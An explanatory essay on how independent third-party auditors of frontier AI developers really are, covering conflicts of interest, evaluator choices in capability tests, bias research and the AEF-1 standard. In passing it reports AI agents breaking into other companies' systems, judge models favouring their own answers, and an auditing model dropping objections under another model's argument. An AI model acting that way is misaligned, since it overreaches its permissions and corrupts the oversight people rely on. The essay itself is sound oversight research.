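# Judging the Independence of Third-Party AI Auditors: Careers, Social Ties and Shared Culture

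## Who audits AI developers, and what independence means

In a third-party AI audit, an outside person or body tests an AI developer's models or checks its practices, then reports a judgement. Anyone who does this work can be called an auditor, and someone who tests models is usually called an evaluator. The audits with the most at stake are those of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Customers, insurers and governments want these audits because much of the evidence about a frontier model is confidential and takes expertise to interpret, and because the developer, which knows the model best, also gains most from a good verdict.

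Companies also have their own auditors. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, describes internal audit as a team that evaluates a company's risk management, controls and governance, and that reports to the board of directors rather than senior management. Such a team can be independent of the managers whose work it checks, but not of the company, which pays its members' salaries. A third-party auditor should be independent of the company as well.

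### Testing a model and checking a company

An evaluator tests a model by giving it tasks, recording what it does and comparing the results with a level that would count as dangerous. The evaluator may rerun the developer's own tests, for example when a company reports that its model falls just short of a dangerous ability to do AI research by itself. The evaluator may also use different methods, including adversarial testing, which means trying to get round the model's safeguards as a malicious user might. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the frontier developers' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, covers both kinds of work.

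An auditor who checks practices reads documents, questions staff and looks for records to find out whether, for example, the company ran the tests its safety policy calls for and whether anybody acted when a monitor raised an alarm. Accountants have long done this sort of work on other subjects. Bloomberg Law's *Global Accounting Bodies Call on Firms to Check AI Systems* (2025) reports on a policy paper in which Ernst & Young and the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants told companies to check the technical performance, internal governance and regulatory compliance of their AI systems. Only the first requires testing the system itself.

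Some audits fall between the two. A reviewer can study how the developer designed its tests, or how it argued from the results that a model was safe, without running the model. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a test of knowledge about pathogens, which might measure general microbiology instead of the ability to make a weapon. A reviewer who read the test's design carefully could catch that problem, but the Forum acknowledges that the reviewer would miss a bug in the software that ran the test.

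Anyone relying on an audit report needs to know which kind of audit it describes, because a good result on one kind is weak evidence of a good result on the other. A model may do well on an evaluator's tests even if the company's procedures are careless, and a company may follow its procedures exactly even if they are weak.

Some outside work is not really an audit. The Forum lists a function called supplementation, in which outsiders design a specialised test for the developer or provide extra staff during a busy period, and it concedes that this is less about evaluating safety claims. A company that used outsiders only in this way could truthfully write that external experts took part in its testing, even though those experts had made no judgement of their own.

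### Who does the work

The auditors come from different professions. METR, a non-profit based in Berkeley, California, measures how long and difficult a task an AI agent can finish on its own. Apollo Research, a research firm founded in London, tests whether models deceive the people who oversee them. Accounting and consulting firms also audit AI, including the consultancy Accenture and Schellman, a cybersecurity assessment firm that now sells assurance for AI. Governments have evaluators too. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is part of the British science ministry, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the US Department of Commerce.

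Different kinds of auditor probably have different weak points. A small non-profit may hire from the same pool of researchers as developers. A large consulting firm has less reason to do so, but it may have other services to sell to the company it audits. A government institute does not depend on developers' fees, though it may need their cooperation to get access to an unreleased model. Being a non-profit or a government body therefore does not make an auditor independent.

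Auditors also differ in their skills. In *Schellman CEO*, Avani Desai (2026), Schellman's chief executive, distinguishes technical evaluators, who understand how models behave and how people attack them, from assurance professionals, who know how to examine governance, controls and evidence. She argues that an audit needs both and that neither background qualifies a person to assess everything. This further narrows an already limited choice of auditors. In August 2025 the Frontier Model Forum said that few organisations could do rigorous and secure assessments of frontier models, so people who know the subject well will often know each other.

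### Independence in fact and in appearance

Financial auditors have long divided independence into two parts, and the same division applies to AI auditing. An auditor is independent in fact when ties to the developer do not sway the auditor's judgement, and independent in appearance when an informed outsider would see no tie likely to sway it.

An evaluator's apparent independence may not match their actual independence. An evaluator whose sister works at the developer may write a completely honest report. Another, with no visible connection to the company, may soften a finding because they privately hope to get a job there.

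Independence in fact makes an auditor's verdict trustworthy, but outsiders cannot observe an auditor's state of mind, and auditors themselves may be poor judges of what influences them. A reader who doubts a report can therefore either repeat the work or look at who did it. A strict rule on appearances will sometimes exclude an honest expert, though, which is a real loss in a small field.

Repeating an assessment is seldom possible. The Frontier Model Forum lists obstacles even for assessors whom the developer has invited in. They may need a nearly identical version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules. The computing is expensive, some of the methods are trade secrets, and the model's answers vary from one run to the next. A hospital choosing a supplier or a legislator reading a summary has far less access and information than an invited assessor, and so must rely mostly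 on whether the assessor appears independent.

A known tie between an auditor and a developer can make a favourable report less reassuring. Suppose, for illustration, that one model in five has defective safeguards, and that an impartial auditor passes 95% of sound models and 10% of defective ones. If that auditor passes a model, the chance that its safeguards are defective falls from 20% to about 2.6%. Now suppose that a reader learns of a tie and thinks there is a 30% chance that the auditor would pass anything the developer submits. For that reader, the chance of defective safeguards after a favourable report is about 8.7%, more than three times as high, even though the auditor may have been impartial.

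In this example, a failing verdict keeps its full weight as evidence, because an auditor who passes everything never issues one. This assumes that ties bias auditors only in the developer's favour, though someone who left the company after a quarrel might be biased against it. Where ties do favour the developer, they make favourable reports less credible, so a developer that wants others to believe its good news has its own reason to choose an auditor without ties.

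### Four kinds of tie

The most familiar tie between an evaluator and a developer is that the developer chooses and pays it. An evaluator may earn a third of its income from one developer, which can hire someone else the next year.

Careers can also tie auditors to the developers they audit. An engineer might test a company's model in the spring and apply for a job there in the autumn. Another auditor might have worked for the developer in the past, or simply be in the same job market as its staff.

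Auditors may also have personal ties to a developer's staff through family, romance, friendship, shared housing, an old school or a common community. For example, the person who signs the audit might share a flat with a researcher on the team that built the safeguards.

The last kind is shared culture, meaning common assumptions about which risks matter, what counts as evidence and how safe a model needs to be. An auditor and a developer might both assume that help with biological weapons is the danger to test for, and neither would think to check how the model treats a user in distress.

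These ties are listed roughly from easiest to hardest to see. Payments leave contracts and invoices, and former jobs appear on a CV. Friendships usually leave no record that an outsider could ask for, so checking for them depends on what people disclose. Shared culture is even harder to detect, since the people who have it may not notice it. Recusal, the withdrawal of a person with a conflict of interest, works against personal ties by removing the one person affected, but it does little about an outlook that the whole audit team shares. Several ties can also develop together, most obviously when evaluators work inside the developer with access close to an employee's.

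### The White House Accord and its missing definition

Around the end of September 2026, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with third-party evaluators. There were already questions about the field's independence. These might have remained a specialist concern for some years, but a set of deadlines has made them urgent.

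On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). OpenAI and Anthropic had already reported that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll, cited in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

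The Accord consists of a page of text and a page of signatures. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: each company is to have internal controls that monitor its models, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator who assesses them, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports. The Accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

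The Accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. (SpaceX now stands in the list where xAI stood in September.) Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, collected the deadlines from the White House statement:

| What each company has agreed to do | Due |
|---|---|
| Create a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
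| Engage an auditor from outside the company | 31 December 2026 |
| Make public a dated plan for its technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Settle the minimum standards that its controls must meet | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene an independent committee of its board to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

That left the companies four weeks to choose an auditor. Stan points out that the auditors have no binding deadline to finish. The dates are also in an awkward order, because a company can hire its auditor a month before it has the minimum standards the auditor would presumably check.

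Under the Accord's single sentence on auditors, as quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), each company must "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended". This appears to mean as the company intended. If so, an auditor could correctly report that a weak control works as designed. The Accord also does not define "independent". The December statement, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, refers only to "an external auditor". That may be shorthand, but "external" is a much weaker condition, which even a firm founded last month by the developer's former head of safety would meet.

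Desai made the main public criticism of this gap in *Fortune* on 6 November. The Accord, Desai wrote, calls for independent assessments but does not specify who is qualified to do them, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could then keep the same promise with audits of very different rigour, and nobody relying on the reports could tell how much confidence each deserved. Desai describes a firm that accepts a narrow scope, runs its tests and issues a favourable report. If that firm also helped to design the controls, it has assessed its own work. If the serious risks lay outside the scope, customers may mistake a limited finding for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai wants auditors to disclose commercial relationships before they start, document how they manage conflicts, work to defined criteria and submit to independent quality review,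 with accreditation where appropriate.

There is a case for leaving "independent" undefined at first. The field is young, and a strict definition written in a hurry might rule out most of the people able to do the work. The Accord's signatories have also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and they could agree on a definition there, although the companies under audit would then be writing the test for their own auditors. A company that wants a definition sooner can look to sources such as state laws or AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard on minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations, but the Accord does not require it to do so.

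Desai has an interest in the answer because Schellman, as the article discloses, sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain business from rules that favoured accreditation. Anyone can check the central complaint against one page of text, so this interest does not weaken it. The remedies need more care because they are ones an established assurance firm already knows how to supply. They also deal best with commercial ties. For example, an auditor could disclose every contract with the developer without mentioning a flatmate on the developer's safety team.

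## Finding where an auditor's judgement shapes a safety test

Having a flatmate on the developer's safety team can affect an auditor's verdict only where the auditor has a choice to make. An auditor makes several decisions before a test produces a number and more afterwards, and most have at least two reasonable answers. *Biased and Biasing* (Dror, 2025), a paper on expert bias in the legal system, calls this latitude "degrees of freedom" and argues that the more of it examiners have, the more room there is for bias.

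### From the choice of risk to the final wording

A dangerous-capability test might measure whether an AI agent can break into a company's computer network without human help. In this example, the model passes if it scores below the level that counts as dangerous, and the developer may then release it without extra safeguards. An auditor's choice is lenient if it makes a pass more likely and strict if it makes a pass less likely.

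Someone has to decide which risks to test. A lenient evaluator covers only the dangers listed in the developer's safety policy. This is defensible, because the company has promised to manage those dangers and readers can compare results across models. A strict evaluator adds dangers that have turned up in use, such as agents that enter outside systems while doing unrelated tasks. Often the evaluator has little say in the choice. According to Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, frontier companies largely control what gets assessed, who does the testing, what the public sees and how people interpret the results. The evaluator must then judge whether to accept the company's scope and whether to state in the report what that scope leaves out.

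When choosing tasks, a lenient evaluator might use only complete break-ins against a well-defended network, since that is the harm in question. A strict one would also test separate steps, such as finding a flaw in a program or stealing a password, because a person could combine them. What evaluators have heard beforehand can influence this choice. Temple Law School's *Brain Lessons*, a summary of a 2020 article by Dror, gives an example from toxicology. A laboratory learns that a dead person had a history of heroin use, goes straight to confirming a few opiates, and skips the standard screening that might have found something else. An evaluator who hears from the developer that a model is weak at some kind of attack may likewise save time by leaving out those tasks.

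The next step is elicitation, the effort to draw out the model's best performance. A lenient evaluator gives the model an ordinary customer's tools and one attempt at each task, which measures the product as sold. A strict evaluator spends weeks on special software and better instructions and allows repeated attempts, because a determined attacker would do the same. The two approaches can produce very different results. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academic papers report AI abilities, cites Apollo Research's observation that models which fail without tools often succeed with a better set-up. Developers' policies may not settle how much effort is enough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's policy half marks on this point because it promised to avoid underestimating the model but did not show that the testers' effort would match a real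 attacker's. Elicitation is probably where a friendly evaluator has the most room to be lenient, since there is always something more to try.

A program can grade some tasks, for example by checking whether the agent retrieved a particular file. For others, a person must interpret a record of what the agent did. A lenient grader counts a run as evidence that the model can do the task only if it succeeded completely, while a strict grader also counts a run in which the model did every difficult step and then made a mistake that any novice could correct.

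An evaluator can set the pass threshold leniently, at the success rate of a skilled professional, or strictly, at the point where the model would noticeably help an amateur. The evaluator must also decide how to allow for chance. If a model completes 19 of 40 tasks, it scores 47.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about a third to just over 60%. If the threshold is 50%, a lenient evaluator would pass the model because its score is lower, while a strict one would fail it because the interval extends above 50%.

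An evaluator has to decide how to count runs in which the model refuses a task or the software crashes partway through. A lenient evaluator counts a refusal as a failure to complete the task, because an ordinary user would meet the same refusal. A strict evaluator excludes those runs, because attackers can get around refusals and a refusal therefore does not show whether the model is able to do the task.

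Finally, the evaluator must word the result. "We found no evidence that the model can carry out an attack unaided" and "the model completed nearly half the tasks, and more effort might have raised this" can both describe the same test. Forensic psychologists face a similar choice when they report scores on the Static-99R, a checklist for estimating how likely a sex offender is to reoffend. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* describes research in which defence evaluators tended to favour five-year reoffending rates and confidence intervals, which convey low risk and high uncertainty, while prosecution evaluators tended to favour ten-year rates and comparison with high-risk groups. These experts already worked mainly for one side, so some may have chosen the side that suited their outlook.

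### One model, two verdicts

In this invented example, an evaluator gives a model 40 hacking tasks, and the model passes the safety test if it scores below 50%. With ordinary tools and one attempt per task, it completes 14. With better tools and repeated attempts, it completes five more. In another three tasks, it does all the hard steps but makes a trivial mistake at the end. It refuses four tasks whatever the set-up. The table gives every combination of lenient and strict choices on elicitation, grading and odd results.

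| Steps at which the evaluator is strict | Tasks completed | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 of 40 | 35.0% | Pass |
| Odd results | 14 of 36 | 38.9% | Pass |
| Grading | 17 of 40 | 42.5% | Pass |
| Grading and odd results | 17 of 36 | 47.2% | Pass |
| Elicitation | 19 of 40 | 47.5% | Pass |
| Elicitation and odd results | 19 of 36 | 52.8% | Fail |
| Elicitation and grading | 22 of 40 | 55.0% | Fail |
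| All three | 22 of 36 | 61.1% | Fail |

No single strict choice changes the verdict here, but strict elicitation combined with either of the others does. The threshold also matters, since the model fails in six of the eight rows at 40% but in only one at 60%. A reviewer who checked the lenient evaluator's decisions one at a time would find each of them reasonable. An evaluator can therefore help a developer by leaning slightly in the same direction at several steps, without doing anything improper.

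Readers can correct for this only if the report describes the choices, and many reports have not. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems, published by developers and outside evaluators between October 2023 and February 2025. Eighteen gave some justification for their methods and 12 stated some of their assumptions, but only three said anything about the evaluators' backgrounds. On a scale from 0 to 2 for how fully they explained each matter, the reports averaged 0.35 for the evaluators' access and resources and 0.15 for how the evaluators were chosen and paid. All seven reports from METR, Apollo Research and UK AISI scored zero on how evaluators were chosen and paid. The scores measure disclosure rather than the quality of the testing, and practice may have improved since.

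### How honest auditors become partial

*Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006), written after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, argues that deliberate corruption is probably the exception among auditors. It describes a far more common process, "moral seduction", in which pressures to slant a conclusion build up so gradually that professionals do not notice them and go on believing that their decisions are justified.

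Selective attention is part of the mechanism. People who want a particular conclusion look for evidence that supports it and scrutinize conflicting evidence more closely. An evaluator who hopes a model will pass a safety test might rerun the test to check for a software bug when the model unexpectedly completes a dangerous task, but accept an unexpected failure at the task without rechecking it. Checking for bugs is good practice, but checking only the unwelcome results biases the findings.

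Small concessions can also escalate over repeated audits. Moore and colleagues suggest how Arthur Andersen might have come to approve Enron's accounts. In the first year, an auditor lets a borderline practice go. In the second, the client pushes slightly past the limit, and an objection would cast doubt on the earlier decision. By the third year, the auditor endorses a clear violation rather than admit two mistakes, and by the fourth, both sides are hiding what they did. This is a hypothesis about Andersen rather than a finding, but it fits repeated AI testing uncomfortably well. An evaluator who accepted light elicitation for one model and then demanded much more for its successor would imply that the first report was weak.

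Moore and colleagues argue that the threat of lawsuits and damaged reputations may not keep auditors impartial, because it is distant and uncertain, while a client's displeasure is immediate. They add that an audit firm may want accuracy even when an individual auditor's career depends on keeping one client happy.

Dror's account is broader, because it includes biases that need no conflict of interest. He lists eight sources. Three relate to the case: the evidence, the reference material with which the expert compares it, and background information that the expert does not need. Four relate to the expert: expectations from past cases, the organisation, training, and personal beliefs and experience. The last is human nature. Fingerprint examiners, for example, should record the features of a crime-scene print before they see the suspect's, since they would otherwise know what to look for.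 An evaluator who reads the developer's score before grading is in much the same position. Dror also rejects two common defences against bias: experience, which can strengthen experts' expectations, and willpower, which does not remove a bias even when the expert knows about it.

### Experiments with forensic experts and accountants

*Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues, 2013) reports the best-known experiment on hired experts. The researchers offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists free training in two risk-assessment tools if they would later do paid work on what appeared to be a large legal case. Of the 118 who took the training, 108 came back. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to the prosecution and the rest to the defence. A real attorney who claimed to represent the assigned side met each expert for about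 15 minutes, and all the experts scored the same offenders' files.

Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores. The effect sizes ranged up to d = 0.85, where d is the gap between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.85 puts the average prosecution expert above about 80% of the defence experts. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that scores on a psychopathy checklist, the PCL-R, differed by about three points on average. When the researchers paired each prosecution expert with each defence expert, the prosecution's score was more than six points higher in 29% of pairs, while ordinary variation would produce a gap that large in fewer than 3%. The gap was smaller on the Static-99R, which Palo Alto University's *What Should Forensic Psychologists Know About PCL-R Training*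 describes as more structured and less dependent on subjective judgement. This fits Dror's point about degrees of freedom. However, not every expert favoured the side they thought had hired them, and because nobody worked for a neutral party, the experiment can't show which side strayed further from an impartial score.

A more recent experiment found a weaker effect. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, asked 159 psychologists and psychology students to assess an allegation of child sexual abuse on behalf of the defence, the accuser's side or the court. The hiring party made no significant difference to their ratings of the allegation's credibility, but those working for the defence gave more weight to points that undermined it. A structured method for comparing hypotheses did not help significantly. The sample was smaller than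 planned and the case was a short online exercise, so the study does not overturn the 2013 result, but it is a reason not to expect a large shift in every setting.

The first experiment in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested 139 working auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms. Each read five short cases in which accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half were told that the company had hired them as its external auditor, and half that they were working for an outside investor. The first group approved the company's accounting 29% of the time and the second group 21% (p = .037), an effect size of roughly d = 0.37. The first group's own valuations also favoured the company more, but the difference was not significant. Whether the auditors made their own valuation before or after judging the company's figures had no significant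 effect either, so asking evaluators to form their own view first may not do much to reduce this bias.

The difference is modest, but the prompt that produced it was only a line in a booklet. The auditors also had reason to be careful, because the consent form mentioned auditor independence and bias, and all of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had just collapsed.

The other two experiments used members of the public, 112 in each, half of whom acted as agents for the buyer or seller of a fictional company. After advising their side, the agents gave a private valuation and earned extra money if it came close to the $14 million estimate of a panel of experts. In the first of these experiments, sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. Buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their figure by about $0.1 million,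 but they were about $4.2 million below the experts. Private valuations were not significantly affected by different pay schemes in this experiment or by a few minutes of getting acquainted in the last one. With only 56 agents spread over six conditions, either experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

None of these people were AI evaluators, so the percentages and effect sizes should not be applied to AI evaluation. The experiments lasted hours at most and did not test the effects of years of contact with a developer or the hope of a job there. Participants mostly worked alone, whereas colleagues may check an AI evaluator's work. Bias is also less able to affect an automatic check on whether an agent retrieved a file than a psychopathy score. The experiments also cannot show which side AI evaluators favour before they are hired. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased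 before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed 206 forensic psychologists and found that stronger opponents of the death penalty were more willing to work for the defence. People who choose to audit AI developers may have been selected by their opinions in a similar way. Still, the findings support a reasonable presumption that an evaluator's sincere belief in their own impartiality is weak evidence of it.

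### When an AI model does the grading

Evaluators often have too many answers for people to read, so they use an AI model to grade them. This removes the influence of a human grader's friendships and career hopes, but models have biases too. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba (Qwen) answered 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model had written them. The researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it, so that a model would not look biased merely for writing good answers.

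All eight models favoured themselves, by 1.22 places on average. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for the smaller Qwen model to 2.94 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Removing the list of grading criteria left the average almost unchanged. Hiding the models' names, a common remedy for human bias, did not prevent the bias, and showing them made it slightly smaller. The models were probably responding to style or habits of reasoning. Doctors have not finished reviewing the answers, so it is unclear whether the models' rankings of themselves or those of their rivals are closer to expert opinion.

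The preference can extend to related models. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four families of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Although no model graded its own answers, a family's answers received 6.7 percentage points more support from a judge of the same family than from other judges. Judges found text from their own family easier to predict, and allowing for that cut the estimated family effect by 61%. These models date from 2024, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones. The paper also cites 2025 work by Goel and colleagues, which found that judges favour models that behave like them. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found the pattern in models that handle images too, though its strength varied widely from model to model.

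However, *CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark of child-safety risks, compared the failure rates that different judges gave each model and found no strong sign that judges were more lenient towards models from their own family. Studies may disagree partly because they measure favouritism differently. In the study by Ansari and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers lower marks than the other judges did, but ranked them more than two places higher.

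The effect of a grader's generosity also depends on the test. A grader who is too generous about whether a model's hacking attempt nearly worked makes the model look more dangerous, which leads to a stricter verdict. The same generosity leads to a more lenient verdict when the grader is judging whether the model's answer to a distressed teenager was acceptable.

An auditor who grades with the developer's own model is therefore tied to the developer through the grader, apart from any ties of money, jobs or friendship. The developer's training shaped what the grader treats as a good or harmful answer, and it may have left the grader and the tested model with the same blind spots. An update could also change the grading standard between audits. The auditor's list of contracts might show a subscription to the model without revealing any of this, and recusal would not help, because no person has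 the conflict. Using another company's model is an obvious improvement, but the auditor must still judge which graders to use. Awuni and colleagues found that changing the make-up of a panel of judges altered 18.5% of outcomes, compared with a panel balanced across model families.

A model that acts as the auditor, rather than just the grader, can also give way to argument. Strange Loop Canon's *Who Audits the Auditors?* describes a blogger's experiment with 150 borderline cases, in which one AI model defended a decision and another audited it. In 12% of cases the auditing model first objected, then declared the decision compliant after an explanation that contained no new evidence. It never wrongly declared a decision compliant in the 25 cases where the other model could not reply. A written reminder to stay independent reduced the rate to 4%. The remaining failures all concerned what a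 developer must disclose about a model's weaknesses before release.

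## What current standards and laws require of auditors

The rules written for AI auditors so far forbid a few financial ties and cover most other ties only by requiring disclosure or using a general word such as "independent". Auditors cannot vouch for their own impartiality, so a useful rule has to rest on facts that someone else can check. It can forbid a tie, which excludes some honest experts, or require the auditor to disclose it. Disclosure keeps those experts available, but readers must then judge how much the tie might have affected the findings, which is hard for anyone who has never taken part in an evaluation.

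### AEF-1 clause by clause

AEF-1 is a standard that evaluators wrote themselves through the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, founded and chairs the Forum. The current text is Version 1, dated 4 December 2025, and Transluce's *Governance* page lists no later version. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes AEF-1 as a test of whether a particular evaluation met minimum conditions of access, resources, analytic autonomy and openness about methods, so it covers more than independence from the developer. The standard runs to about 19 pages and includes a checklist that evaluators can publish with their reports. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes several of the clauses that bear on independence.

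**Ownership.** Section 2.2 contains the plainest prohibition: "The system provider did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator." The system provider is normally the developer, so a developer's subsidiary could not meet this condition. An evaluator in which the developer holds a 5% stake probably could, since a small shareholder does not usually control a company. Section 2.4(3) requires the evaluator to disclose any stake that the developer's competitors hold in it.

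Section 2.4(5) of the standard requires evaluators to state whether anyone working on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the developer or its direct competitors. Because this requirement is in the standard's disclosure section, such employment does not appear to disqualify an evaluator automatically.

AEF-1 covers direct equity held by a spouse, a spousal equivalent or a dependant. The word "direct" presumably excludes shares held through an investment fund. That exclusion makes sense for a pension fund with thousands of holdings, but less so for a venture fund that has put most of its money into one AI company. If an auditor's husband works at the developer, the equity provision would apply only if he also owns shares in it.

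**Funding.** The ban on financial control also limits how a developer may fund an evaluator, but the threshold for control is high. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out more specific terms for evaluators who work inside developers. Under those terms, frontier companies should not own or govern the evaluation organisation or have other significant commercial business with it, and no payment or reward should depend on the findings. More than 100 people had signed the letter when the Forum published it in September, but it is a call to developers and does not amend AEF-1.

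Section 2.4 requires evaluators to have "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation". This is the broadest of the clauses and could cover a close friendship or a job application. But the evaluator decides what counts as relevant, and people who do not think a tie has influenced them may see no reason to mention it.

**Publication.** Adan and colleagues explain that analytic autonomy, in AEF-1, includes control over the scope of the evaluation, its methods and how the evaluator presents the results. Such control is difficult when the evidence is confidential. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came with an unusually full account of the terms. Under these terms, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose any redactions and say whether its findings depended significantly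 on the missing material. METR freely shared its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers advance faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Readers of that report have METR's own verdict and know roughly what was left out, but they must take much of the reasoning on trust. The more a developer redacts, the more readers must rely on the auditor's trustworthiness. As a partial remedy, Kalkar and colleagues suggest giving the full report, including confidential material, to the body that licenses auditors, and giving the public a shorter statement of the result and its limits. They would not let companies use confidentiality to suppress a material finding. Developers can also exert control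 well before publication. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a developer with too much power over evaluators' access, notes or records could undermine their independence or credibility.

### Joe Bak-Coleman's criticism

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman has criticized the Forum in two posts. The first, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), was about donors to the Forum's members and the movement of staff between evaluators, funders and AI companies. People involved in the project responded by pointing to AEF-1. In the second post, on 3 December, Bak-Coleman argued that AEF-1 was full of loopholes and made evaluations that companies had captured look independent.

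That post opens with an invented case. A brother and sister found an AI company with their father's money. The brother gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and starts an evaluation organisation that their father's charity helps fund. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary, with shares to replace those he gave up. He also fears that the company won't invite him back to evaluate it if his report is harsh, so he writes a favourable one and takes the job. Bak-Coleman says no specific prompt in the AEF-1 checklist would catch any of these conflicts.

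Section 2.4 would still require the brother to disclose potential conflicts, and an offer from his sister is almost certainly one. The criticism is therefore strongest when aimed at the checklist. Specific questions are still useful alongside a general duty to disclose, because they remind honest people of ties they hadn't thought of as conflicts, and anyone who wants to hide a tie has to give a false answer instead of just leaving it out.

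The wording supports Bak-Coleman on past and future jobs. A question about who "simultaneously" works for the developer leaves out someone who resigned last month, finished a consulting contract last week or has an offer waiting. Academic journals usually ask about a longer period. *PNAS*, for example, treats competing interests as relevant if they occurred in the 48 months before submission.

One of Bak-Coleman's three examples from published evaluations is METR's assessment of Anthropic. An evaluator was reportedly in talks about a job at Anthropic, while the checklist answer on simultaneous employment was "No", which would have been accurate. Bak-Coleman links to the report's own section on disclosures, so METR may well have told readers about the talks separately. If it did, the general duty to disclose covered something the specific question missed, although the evaluator still took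 part.

In another example, a researcher who had consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion later co-wrote a Transluce report evaluating GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. The same researcher is listed as a contributor on GPT-4o's system card, the document in which OpenAI described the model and its testing. In a third case, a former OpenAI employee joined METR and worked on a report that evaluated OpenAI, but the report's AEF-1 checklist does not list that recent employment. These cases show that the omission affects real evaluations, though not that anyone slanted a finding. A better question would fit on one line: "Has anyone on the team worked or consulted for the developer or a competitor in the past four years, or discussed future work with either?"

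Bak-Coleman is also right that section 2.2 bars control by the developer but does not expressly bar control by a competitor. OpenAI could in principle control an evaluator that assesses Anthropic, as long as the evaluator disclosed any stake OpenAI held. The American Heart Association and American College of Cardiology have a stricter rule for the panels that write their guidelines. A member with a tie to a competing drug's maker may join the discussion but may not vote on recommendations affected by that tie.

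The closest real case is Goodfire. Anthropic invested in it in April 2025, and OpenAI named it as an embedded assessor in November 2026. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements do not say whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. A rival's stake in an auditor would cast doubt mainly on an unfavourable verdict, whereas a tie to the developer casts doubt mainly on a favourable one.

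AEF-1 covers equity held by spouses and dependants, so the complaint that it ignores relatives is only partly right. It does not cover equity held by a financially independent sister, a close friend or a former colleague. The prompt is also limited to what relatives own, so it misses a brother who leads the team under evaluation but has no shares.

Donors are a harder problem. In the first post, Bak-Coleman says that many of the Forum's members belong to a network that grew with money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct charity to where it does the most good and has funded much work on AI risks. One example is Guidelight, whose chief executive has been an adviser at OpenAI and AI programme director at the funder Longview Philanthropy. If a donor also owns shares in a developer, a damaging report could cost the donor money. Section 2.2 would not apply, because it covers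 control by the developer and does not mention the developer's shareholders.

There is still a good argument for grants. Adan and colleagues studied who controls the money, computing and model access that evaluations depend on. They counted philanthropic grants as under the evaluator's control for the funded period, because the model provider cannot withdraw them, and credits from a provider as only partly under its control. A grant from an investor in Anthropic may therefore free an evaluator from Anthropic's direct pressure while leaving a weaker, less visible financial link. An evaluator might not know what its donors own, so any rule on such links would have to require major donors to disclose their holdings.

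Bak-Coleman's remaining complaint is that AEF-1 can't deal with an evaluator's hope that the developer will give it access again. Adan and colleagues, who are much less hostile to the standard, point out that it presupposes an evaluator with enough access to be assessed. They ask instead whether that evaluator could keep working, and test a model adversarially, without risking its access. A checklist for one evaluation is poorly suited to that question, because the pressure comes from the prospect of future evaluations.

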